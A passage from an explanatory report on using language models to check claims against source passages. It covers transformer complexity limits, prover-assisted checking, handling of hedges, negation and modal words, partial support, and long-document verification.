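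Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) make this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Earlier work had shown that a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates.

Some inference problems are probably outside TC⁰. Suppose a passage contains statements such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", in any order and mixed with irrelevant ones. To decide whether "if A then Z" follows, a checker has to find a path from A to Z, which is the directed graph connectivity problem. A single pass cannot solve this problem for inputs of every size unless TC⁰ equals the complexity class NL, which most theorists doubt. Deciding what follows from rules with several conditions, such as "if A and B then C" (Horn clauses), is at least as hard.

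Written thinking changes what a transformer can compute, and the effect depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but not every chain of conditionals |
| About n | Anything that a finite-state machine can do |
| About n² | Chains of conditionals of any length |
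| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including Horn clauses |

The positive results in this table assume a slightly idealised transformer, and the limits rest on standard but unproved assumptions. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that allowing a transformer even slightly more steps enlarges the set of problems it can solve.

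He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit on small transformers. The models had to multiply a sequence of elements from a 60-member mathematical group, which is like applying a series of rotations to an object and naming its final orientation. Without writing anything down, a two-layer model could track about 8 steps, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Models trained to write out each intermediate result solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced those intermediate results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

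Those figures show what an architecture can compute after training for one task, which is a poor guide to what a general model has learned to do. Qwen3-32B, a large general model, did far worse when given the same task in words. It named the right orientation for 62% of four-rotation problems with thinking enabled and for at most 3% without it. At eight rotations, it was right only 29% of the time even with thinking.

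He and colleagues apply their theorems to Jev, which they assume is a one-pass transformer. The assumption is natural, but Jev's architecture is secret. Their argument also covers decision models trained to reproduce the verdicts a model reaches after thinking. Such training can help a model use its single pass better, but it can't add a second pass.

More layers help, within limits. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and Horn clauses, using problems that needed up to six rounds of inference. As the models grew from 8 to 128 layers, direct answers became about as accurate as answers with written steps on problems of that depth. On deeper problems, up to twelve rounds, answers with written steps were still more accurate.

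Vompa and Tammet also had to keep the models from relying on shortcuts. In their original data, statements that followed from the rules tended to appear more often in the problem, so a model could do fairly well by counting how often a statement appeared. They added near-identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced this correlation from 0.43 to 0.08. Letting every word in the problem attend to every other word also helped, because most language models process text from left to right and can't use a later sentence to interpret an earlier one. A rule that appears before the fact it applies to may therefore be harder to use in one pass.

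### From complexity theory to ordinary passages

Written thinking also has limits. Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to n basic statements, and any of them could be a counterexample that rules out entailment. A counterexample is easy to verify, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Propositional entailment is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP, written thinking of polynomial length won't solve every case.

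First-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between things, which makes entailment harder to decide. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide first-order entailment in every case. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the passage entails the claim, but it may never end if the passage doesn't.

These results don't determine how well a checker will do on a news report, because they describe the hardest cases, or what happens as problems grow without limit, while the museum passage takes three steps. The same limits apply to every computer, and undecidability doesn't stop people from reading contracts. He and colleagues point out that even when no fixed-depth circuit solves a task completely, one may still get nearly all typical cases right. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also notes that a transformer's abilities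 depend on its depth, width, numerical precision and input length, among other things, so none of these theorems implies that transformers can't reason.

A model may also perform poorly on a task it could solve in theory. He and colleagues include a task that a model could in principle solve completely in one pass, but without written steps their trained models got only a quarter of the longest problems right, because they had not learned the solution during training.

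In the best evidence on ordinary claims, ClearCheck did about equally well whether it wrote out its reasoning or answered directly. The claims tested may need few enough steps for a single pass, or the written reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model may be too poor to help. Either way, this result doesn't suggest that the depth limit is what holds small checkers back on HoVer.

When a chain of inference is long, a one-pass checker can still be useful if another model writes out the steps. He et al. show that one pass can check an argument when each step follows easily from the input and a few earlier steps. In the museum example, a decision model given the steps would only have to answer three easy questions, whereas one given only the conclusion would have to do all the inference itself.

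### Translating the passage and running a prover

A theorem prover takes statements in formal logic and searches for a proof mechanically. It applies rules without error, chains them for as long as its time allows, and doesn't care whether the conclusion is believable. Its weakness is that it can't read English. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, gave the reading to a language model with 4 billion parameters and left the logic to a prover called Prover9. Their system handles a syllogism in three stages:

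1. Parse and translate. The model turns each sentence into a logical formula, keeping the same symbol for the same term throughout. "All roses are flowers" becomes ∀x (rose(x) → flower(x)).
2. Convert. A simple program rewrites the formulas in the prover's own notation.
3. Prove. Prover9 looks for a proof of the conclusion from the premises.

The system was 95.3% accurate on the contest's basic English task. On their own validation data, Kartáč and colleagues also changed one part at a time:

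| Set-up | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model translates, prover decides | 95.8 |
| Model translates directly into the prover's notation | 86.0 |
| Model judges the original argument by itself | 84.2 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas by itself | 79.2 |

Comparing the top and bottom rows separates errors in reading logical form from errors in reasoning. Given formulas from which the prover reached 95.8%, the model scored over 16 points lower when it had to do the logic itself. A model this small had more trouble applying rules than reading logical form, at least on sentences this simple. Much larger models already judge textbook syllogisms almost perfectly, so they have less to gain from a prover.

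The prover also shows which premises an argument needs. Kartáč and colleagues removed each premise in turn, reran the proof, and counted the premise as relevant if the proof failed. This method identified the relevant premises with an F1 of 87.8, compared with 72.7 when the language model chose them. A fact-checker could use it to find the sentences that a verdict depends on.

When the prover does the logic, translation becomes the main source of error. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 31 mistakes their system made on the basic task across the validation and test data. Ten were wrong labels in the dataset, and 15 came from differences over how to interpret a sentence or which arguments count as syllogisms. The other six were clear translation mistakes. In one, the model translated "not composed of computers" as a new property, "noncomputer", instead of "not a computer". The prover treated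 "noncomputer" and "computer" as unrelated symbols, so it found no proof.

Sometimes the correct translation into logic is unclear. One premise was "It is not true that any flower is a plant", which can mean that some flowers aren't plants or that no flower is. The other premise was that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion was that some roses aren't plants. The conclusion follows from the second reading, provided roses exist, but not from the first, because the roses may all be among the flowers that are plants. The prover gives the right answer for either formula, but someone has to choose between them before it runs.

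Akinfaderin and Diallo show that a prover can reject valid arguments when a language model mistranslates them into logical formulas. The prover they used, Z3, looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false, and accepts the argument if there is none. Used alone, Z3 rejected 97.6% of the invalid arguments, but it also rejected about half the valid ones because the formulas were wrong. For example, the model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, as "no humans are made of glass". In another case, it treated "the class of birds" and "birds" as different things.

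Nearly all these errors lead to rejection because a proof needs every piece to fit, so a random mistake usually breaks a valid argument and rarely makes an invalid one valid. In the close votes that Z3 settled, it overruled the majority of the language models 30 times. It was right in 19 of those cases, and in the other 11 it rejected a valid argument.

The two systems' translation methods probably explain most of the difference in their accuracy. Akinfaderin and Diallo forced every sentence into one of four standard patterns, while Kartáč and colleagues let the model write formulas freely in a notation it had often seen in training. Both drew on the same contest data, and prover-based verdicts were right 74.7% of the time with the fixed patterns and 95.8% with the free formulas.

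Translation errors may not always lead to such cautious verdicts. If the translator drops a condition, such as "among people who live alone", the formula becomes stronger than the sentence, and the prover may accept an overstated claim. The proof would still be valid, which could make the wrong verdict more convincing.

Ordinary passages are also much harder to translate than syllogisms. A prover can use only what its formulas contain, so it can't infer that a conference in Lyon took place in France unless somebody adds that Lyon is in France. Without such additions, it tests only logical entailment and rejects many claims that any reader would accept, but the translator who supplies them can add a false or disputed assumption. Contradictory passages cause a different problem, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every claim. Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore check whether the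 premises are consistent before asking for a proof, and a fact-checker would need to do the same.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Doubts about whether language models can sustain long chains of deduction have to account for a recent mathematical proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used further computer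 checks to confirm both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The proof shows that a language model working with a mathematician can produce a very long chain of valid inferences, on a problem that experts had failed to solve for over 160 years. A three-step claim about a grant application is far simpler. The proof is strong evidence against the view that language models only imitate the surface of an argument, and against the view that fixed depth prevents them from reasoning at length. If a leading model with time to think misjudges a short passage, the reason is probably not that it can't chain inferences.

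The proof is much weaker evidence about reading. Loeffler and Stoll report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that mathematicians had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's mathematical library. Such a statement specifies what a proof must establish, so nobody has to rely on a model's interpretation of an informal sentence.

Lean also rejects every invalid step, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that pass. A model that misreads "only if" as "if" while checking a passage gets no such warning, and its next inference may be valid given the mistake. A model can therefore succeed in Lean and still make errors fairly often on text where its steps aren't checked.

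Even in mathematics, a computer doesn't check everything. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, explains that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A program can list any extra axioms and find gaps the author left open, but a person has to read the formal statement to judge whether it matches the conjecture in the title.

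Checking the translation is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and many mathematicians can examine it once and for all. In fact-checking, each passage and claim would need a new translation, often of words such as "apologised" or "effective" that have no agreed formal definition. A checker built from a leading model and a prover could therefore make no logical mistakes and still give the wrong verdict. A person who wanted to be sure would have to compare the formulas with the original sentences.

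## Hedges, negation, quantities and other qualifications

A qualification is any word or phrase that limits a statement, such as "may", "not", "at least" or "people who live alone". A claim can repeat nearly every word of a passage and still be unsupported because it drops or changes a qualification.

### Upward and downward inference

"Some older adults fell" supports "some adults fell", but "all older adults fell" doesn't support "all adults fell". Both are upward inferences, because the claim replaces a group with a broader one. A downward inference replaces a group with a narrower one and is valid with "all", so "all adults fell" supports "all older adults fell".

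Linguists explain the difference by treating words such as "some" and "all" as relations between two sets, here older adults and people who have fallen. Q(A, B) means "Q of the As are Bs". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines Q as upward monotone if Q(A, B) guarantees Q(A, B′) whenever B′ contains B, and as downward monotone if the guarantee holds whenever B contains B′. "Many" is upward monotone, so if many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. "Few" is downward monotone, so if few people ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work.

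The same test works for the group, and the two answers can differ:

| Statement | The group can become | The property can become |
|---|---|---|
| Some older adults fell | Broader | Broader |
| At least four older adults fell | Broader | Broader |
| All older adults fell | Narrower | Broader |
| No older adults fell | Narrower | Narrower |
| At most three older adults fell | Narrower | Narrower |

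"No older adults fell" supports the more specific claim that no women over 65 fell on the stairs. Some statements support more general claims instead. Putting "not" in front of a statement reverses the direction in either case, so "not all older adults fell" supports "not all adults fell". Some expressions allow neither direction. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives the example of "at least 6 or at most 2". If two people fell and two others stumbled, "at least 6 or at most 2 people fell" is true, but "at least 6 or at most 2 people fell or stumbled" is false.

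A comparison of averages in one group also doesn't establish the same result for a subgroup or for a broader group such as all adults, which is why medical results are so easy to overstate. Suppose that people living with others average one fall on a drug and two on a placebo, while people living alone average two falls on either. Overall, people on the drug average fewer falls, but those living alone don't. A checker therefore can't accept a claim about a subgroup just because the passage covers the whole group.

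The table below applies these points to sentences adapted from the invented trial passage.

| Qualification | Text | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The drug may reduce falls. | It is possible that the drug reduces falls. | The drug reduces falls. |
| Negation | There was no significant difference among participants who lived alone. | The trial did not find a significant difference for people living alone. | The drug has no effect on people who live alone. |
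| Modal word | Doctors may offer the drug. | Doctors are allowed to offer the drug. | Doctors must offer the drug. |
| Number | The trial included 412 adults. | The trial included more than 400 adults. | The trial included more than 450 adults. |
| Named group | Participants over 65 had fewer falls on the drug than on the placebo. | In a trial of people over 65, the drug group had fewer falls. | Adults of all ages have fewer falls on the drug. |
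| Cause | People who chose to take the drug fell less often than people who did not. | Taking the drug was associated with fewer falls. | The drug prevented falls. |

In the last row, people who chose the drug may have been more careful to begin with. The placebo group in the original passage makes that explanation less likely, although a strict reader could object that the passage never mentions random assignment.

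### Negation

According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 and similar models often ignored negation, and that larger models did no better, or even did worse, unless they were also trained to follow instructions.

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, tested newer models with paired claims. Ordinary datasets are a poor test because they contain so little negation: only 4.3% of the SNLI claims they examined had a common negative word, and 1.9% of those from FEVER. They built their pairs as follows:

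1. Take passages and claims from SNLI and FEVER, leaving out claims that the passage doesn't address.
2. Use a program to negate each claim's main verb, or to remove a negation already there, and correct the results by hand.
3. Translate everything from English into Czech, German and Ukrainian.

The English sets have 2,600 passages from FEVER and 6,261 from SNLI. Each passage supports one of the two claims and contradicts the other. A model that handles negation should be equally accurate on both versions and give them opposite verdicts.

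The nine models tested had between 1.5 billion and 123 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally did better. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave opposite verdicts for 38–65% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, while the 72-billion-parameter version did so for 70–93%. For Llama 3, the range rose from 49–81% at 3 billion parameters to 79–95% at 70 billion. Size mattered more on FEVER, where passages contain specific facts, than on SNLI, where they are short image captions. The differences between languages were not statistically significant, although the abstract describes performance as dependent on language.

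Some of the remaining errors may come from the data. For example, the translation software translated "a man isn't eating pb and j" (peanut butter and jelly) into a Ukrainian sentence about a man not eating ice cream with soybeans. The measure also counts any pair of opposite verdicts as a success, even if both verdicts are wrong.

These datasets also lack claims that the passage doesn't address, which is a more important gap for fact-checking. If a passage doesn't mention side effects, it supports neither "the drug caused serious side effects" nor "the drug caused no serious side effects", so adding "no" shouldn't change the verdict. A model that reversed its verdict whenever it saw a negation would appear perfectly sensitive to negation on these datasets, but it would wrongly judge the second claim to be supported.

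More recent work suggests that negation is still a weakness for some models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy changed greatly depending on whether a question expressed the same negation with a prefix or with "not". It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation. That audit concerned ethical decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about checking claims.

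### Must, may and might

Modal words express what is required, allowed, certain or possible. "You must submit the form" supports "you are allowed to submit the form", but not the reverse. "You are not required to attend" doesn't support "you are not allowed to attend", and a checker that confuses the two could badly misjudge a summary of a contract or a public-health rule.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 640 single-premise inferences about obligation and permission and 480 about certainty and possibility. Without examples, GPT-4o correctly judged 84.2% of the inferences about obligation and permission and 93.8% of those about certainty and possibility. With one worked example of each pattern, its score on obligation and permission rose to 97.0%, though Ozeki and colleagues caution that it may have been copying the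 patterns. Step-by-step reasoning raised that score only from 84.2% to 85.3%.

Models did surprisingly badly on the simple inference from "must" to "may", and only Llama 3.3 70B handled it well. The wording of the problems seems to explain part of this. In one, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". The benchmark marks this as valid, treating "can choose to" as permission. GPT-4o rejected it because "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to.

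GPT-4o's answer is better for fact-checking, because a summary saying that tenants "can choose to" buy insurance is misleading if their lease requires it. Some of the measured error on this pattern therefore comes from mistakes in the benchmark.

The models made a clearer mistake with "or". In the standard logic of obligation, "you must tell the truth" entails "you must tell the truth or lie", because any statement entails itself with an alternative added. Ordinary readers reject the inference because the conclusion appears to permit lying. Ozeki and colleagues also reject it, but the models tended to accept it. Handing the logic to a theorem prover that uses the standard rules wouldn't fix this error, because the prover would accept the inference too.

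Prior belief also affected the results. Without examples, GPT-4o correctly answered 94.0% of the problems about obligation and permission that agreed with common sense, but 72.3% of those that went against it. All five models date from 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

### Dropped hedges and broad generalisations

Models often remove qualifications when they summarise, and that determines what a checker has to catch. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they were based on. They looked for three changes that broaden a result:

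- **From a quantity to a generic:** "75% of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve". A generic is a general statement with no word such as "some" or "most".
- **From past to present tense:** "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain".
- **From a finding to advice:** "patients benefited from therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of one of these broad kinds, compared with 65 of GPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Asking the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Across different prompts and sets of abstracts, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B produced 26 to 73 more broad summaries per 100 than there were broad originals. For Claude models, the difference was between −1 and 20. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the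 models' summaries than in experts' summaries of the same articles.

These are tests of writing, and a broad summary isn't always unsupported. Many readers would take "the treatment reduces pain" as a normal way to report that it reduced pain in a trial. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the breadth of each summary with that of the original text and didn't ask whether the evidence justified the broader statement, so their rates aren't rates of unsupported claims. But they show that claims a checker receives from another model are likely to be broader than the passage while keeping most of its wording.

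A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested more directly how models read such claims. The researchers took 18 research conclusions and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense and one with a hedge. They asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Laypeople took the generics to be broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

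This tendency to read generics broadly could make a checker either too strict or too lenient. If the claim is generic and the passage describes one trial, the checker should reject the claim as broader than the passage. If the passage contains the generic, it may accept a claim such as "statins reduce the risk for everyone". Peters and colleagues asked the models for ratings, not entailment verdicts, so their results don't show how often either happens.

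Hedges can disappear when a model rewrites a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that rewriting distorted how certain a text sounded even when its length barely changed. In repeated rewrites of chest X-ray reports, the new versions stayed close to the originals on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, despite the changes in certainty. A checker that relies mostly on overall similarity would miss those changes.

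Whether a checker notices a dropped hedge can also depend on which passage it is given. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. Outside the humanities and social sciences, it rated discussion sections as the most cautious and abstracts as more confident. Thelwall didn't compare these ratings with human ones. If they are roughly right, a checker that is given only the abstract will accept some claims that the authors qualify later in the paper.

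### Partial support

Many claims match the passage except for one detail that it doesn't support. A checker with only two verdicts should call such a claim unsupported, but an editor would find a third verdict, "partially supported", more useful, especially if the checker also identified the unsupported detail.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common these cases are in medical answers. They gave 14 models 222 questions based on four clinical guidelines, with the relevant sections, and told them to follow every claim with a supporting word-for-word quote. A program checked that the quotes were genuine. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotes supported all, part or none of each claim, or contradicted it.

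| Model | Claims with a genuine quote (%) | Fully supported by the quotes (%) | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Of the Claude Opus 5 claims that lacked full support, 399 had partial support and two had none. In one partly supported claim, the model wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not when to start.

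Claim length explains some of the difference between models. When Opus 5 gave a genuine quote, the quote fully supported 59% of claims under 25 words but only 28% of claims of 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 had a higher rate at every length. Opus 5's rate of full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for a quote that supported every point in the claim, rather than just a short quote.

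The last column of the table shows how much the verdict depends on which text the checker gets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the sections that each model had read and usually found a passage for the missing detail, so the guideline supported most of these claims even though the quote did not. The figures may slightly overstate how often the guideline supports the claims, because a program confirmed that each new passage was genuine, but no person is reported to have confirmed that it supplied the missing detail.

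Over all 14 models, 3,145 claims with a genuine quote fell short of full support. The judge put each into one of four categories:

| Reason | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a detail missing from the quote | 2,725 | 87% |
| Strengthened a recommendation, for instance from "should" to "must" | 293 | 9% |
| Widened the group, for instance from diabetic patients to all patients | 115 | 4% |
| Turned an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

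Each claim got only one label, even if it had two faults, so the smaller categories may be undercounted. The judges also disagreed about these categories. In the same answers by Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 40 strengthened claims, GPT-5-mini found 22 and Grok 4.3 found 20. Causal errors may be rare because clinical guidelines consist largely of recommendations.

### How well the judge recognised partial support

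To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 91% of the claims.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | First annotator: fully supported | Second annotator: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Partially supported | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| Not supported or contradicted | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In this sample, the judge made no mistakes when it accepted a claim in full, but with only 30 such cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. All its mistakes were rejections, in whole or in part, of claims that an annotator would have accepted.

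That strictness makes the models' scores look worse. If four or five in every 30 of Opus 5's "partial" verdicts should have been "full", its rate of full support would be about 45–47% instead of 37%. This correction is rough because the 30 cases came from a mixed sample, but the corrected rate would still be far below GPT-5.4's.

A rate of partial support is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge. GPT-5-mini's verdicts were close to those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Grok 4.3 was much stricter. DeepSeek found full support for 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims, while Grok found it for only 53.6%. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a comparison between Grok and the human annotators, so it is unclear how much of this difference is error.

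### When a model is stricter than a person

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, April 2026) found a similar disagreement about overstatement. The study collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos. Three other models compared each claim with the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast each judged 3.7% to 6.5% of the claims unsupported, depending on the subject, while GPT-5.2 judged 12.2% to 18.7% unsupported. GPT-5.2 labelled 60–66% of the claims it rejected "overstated", whereas the other two mostly rejected claims for including specific details that were not in the source.

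Human annotators didn't settle which judge was right. One labelled 102 claims and accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute these 12 disagreements to GPT-5.2's stricter standard for overstatement. Another annotator labelled a different set of 101 claims and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% of them.

The paper doesn't print the 12 claims, but it prints the judges' instructions, which include two rules that can conflict. One is to accept a claim that accurately summarises the video's topic, action or prediction. The other is to mark a claim as overstated if it changes "some" to "all" or "might" to "is". Both rules apply to a claim that gets the gist right but drops a "might". GPT-5.2 seems to have given more weight to the second rule, and the annotator to the first.

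The second rule is the right one for entailment. "The drug might help" doesn't support "the drug helps", even if the claim captures the gist. GPT-5.2 was therefore right to reject any of the 12 disputed claims that dropped a real qualification, but wrong to reject any that only sounded more confident. It's unknown how many there were of each. The case for the annotator is weaker than it looks, though, because at least ten of the 12 claims had no second annotator who accepted them. Both annotators labelled 49 of the claims, and GPT-5.2 rejected at most two of those they both accepted.

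GPT-5.2's explanation for a rejection is less trustworthy than the rejection. In one example, a video puts the share of autistic people with a certain subtype at 19%, and the claim puts it at 14%. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected the claim but called it "overstated", although 14% is too low. Its count of overstated claims therefore includes some ordinary factual errors.

The human labels also can't show what share of GPT-5.2's many extra rejections were correct. Most of the disagreement in the full audit is over claims that Gemini 3 Flash accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected, but the labelled sets contain relatively few of these. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose the labelled claims so that Gemini had rejected about half of them, though it rejected only about one in 20 overall.

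Here the model was stricter than a person, whereas in GrayFacts models mostly accepted claims that annotators had rejected. Strictness seems to depend on the instructions and the model or annotator, so a developer has to choose a standard and test whether the checker follows it.

A model that judges strictly can fail to recognize supported claims. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, instructed three small models to pay close attention to numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers when checking scientific claims. Qwen3 8B wrongly accepted only 3% of the claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 17% for Mistral 7B, but it answered "not enough evidence" for 34% of the supported claims. The instruction may not have caused Qwen's errors on supported claims, because the models saw only five sentences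 from each source and there was no comparison without the instruction.

### Which qualifications models handle

Simple negation and the basic relations between "must" and "may" are probably minor problems for the leading models of late 2026. Large models from 2024 already handled most such cases, and some of their apparent errors came from flaws in the tests. Small models and unusual forms of negation are riskier. None of these studies included a decision model, so a decision model needs its own test.

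Current models are also good at noticing an added detail, such as a date or dose that the passage doesn't contain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this with thinking turned off, and where it disagreed with people, it was too strict. Models have more trouble judging whether a claim keeps the passage's hedges and limits on scope. They drop these qualifications when writing, and some capable judges find two or three times as many unsupported claims as others, largely because they disagree about what counts as overstatement.

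The evidence on other qualifications is thin. None of the 2026 evaluations above scores checkers separately on numbers, words such as "all" and "most", named groups, or the difference between cause and association. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which ChatGPT had particular trouble with conditional causal claims softened by hedges, but that work is too old to show how current models perform.

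A good test would follow the paired design that Vrabcová and colleagues used for negation. Each passage would come with two claims that differ only in one qualification, such as "older adults" versus "adults", and people would label whether the passage supports each claim. The change would need to remove the support in some pairs but not all, because otherwise a checker could score well by rejecting every claim whose wording differs from the passage.

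## Long documents and scattered evidence

A simple claim is harder to check against a long document than against a paragraph. The checker has to find the relevant sentences among thousands of others, and it may have to combine sentences many pages apart. If the claim is about what the document leaves out, the checker has to read all of it.

In an invented 60-page staff handbook, page 5 lets staff carry over up to five days of unused leave. Page 41 excludes employees on fixed-term contracts from that rule. Page 52 mentions that all research assistants have fixed-term contracts. No page mentions sabbaticals.

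| Claim | Verdict | Pages the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The normal limit on carried-over leave is five days. | Supported | 5 |
| Research assistants cannot carry over leave. | Supported | 41 and 52 |
| A research assistant can carry over five days of leave. | Contradicted | 41 and 52, although page 5 seems to support it |
| The handbook does not mention sabbaticals. | Supported | All 60 |

### Whole documents and chunks

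A checker can read a document whole if it fits in the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of up to a million tokens, enough for several novels. Alternatively, the checker can split the document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words and judge the claim against every chunk, or against a few that a search program has picked out. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about full-length novels, includes a typical version of the search method. A program ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question and passes only the top three to the model, with a warning that they may be noisy.

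Chunking keeps each judgement short and cheap, but the checker then needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The usual rule is the one *MiniCheck* applies to multiple documents, which is to accept the claim if at least one of them supports it. Suppose each page of the handbook is a chunk:

- **The claim that a research assistant can carry over five days:** the checker accepts it, because page 5 on its own supports it. Rejecting any claim that a chunk contradicts would not help. Page 41 doesn't mention research assistants and page 52 doesn't mention leave, so neither contradicts the claim alone.
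- **The claim that research assistants cannot carry over leave:** the checker rejects it, because no single page supports it.
- **The claim about sabbaticals:** no single page can support it, because another page might mention them. The checker would have to ask each page whether it mentions sabbaticals and accept the claim only if every answer is no.

Chunking can separate a finding from its exception, which makes a checker too lenient with some claims and too strict with others. Overlapping chunks help when two sentences fall on either side of a boundary, but not when they are 36 pages apart.

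Accepting a claim when any single chunk appears to support it also makes false acceptances more likely in longer documents. If a checker wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant chunks, and these errors are independent, it will accept an unsupported claim about 45% of the time in a 60-chunk document (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

Reading the document whole avoids all of these problems in principle. In practice the model still has to notice the sentence on page 41.

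### Claims about whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests this with NoCha, short for "a novel challenge", a benchmark of claims about novels. People who had recently read a novel for their own reasons wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed in a single respect. One pair differed in whether a character can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. The true claim is that she can't, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

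The benchmark has 1,001 such pairs about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The books average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000. A model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25% and answering "true" every time scores zero.

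In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. None of the models with downloadable weights did better than guessing.

These scores look worse than the balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact partly because the pair rule is strict. When the claims were scored individually, GPT-4o accepted 77.5% of the true ones and rejected 75.9% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 76.7%. Good checkers at the time scored about the same on much shorter documents, although the claims are too different for a direct comparison. People did far better. Second readers hired by Karpinska and colleagues agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%.

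*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o1-preview had overtaken GPT-4o and led the benchmark with 67.4%. If o1-preview's errors were spread much like GPT-4o's, it judged a little over 80% of individual claims correctly. Several generations of models have followed, and they probably do better.

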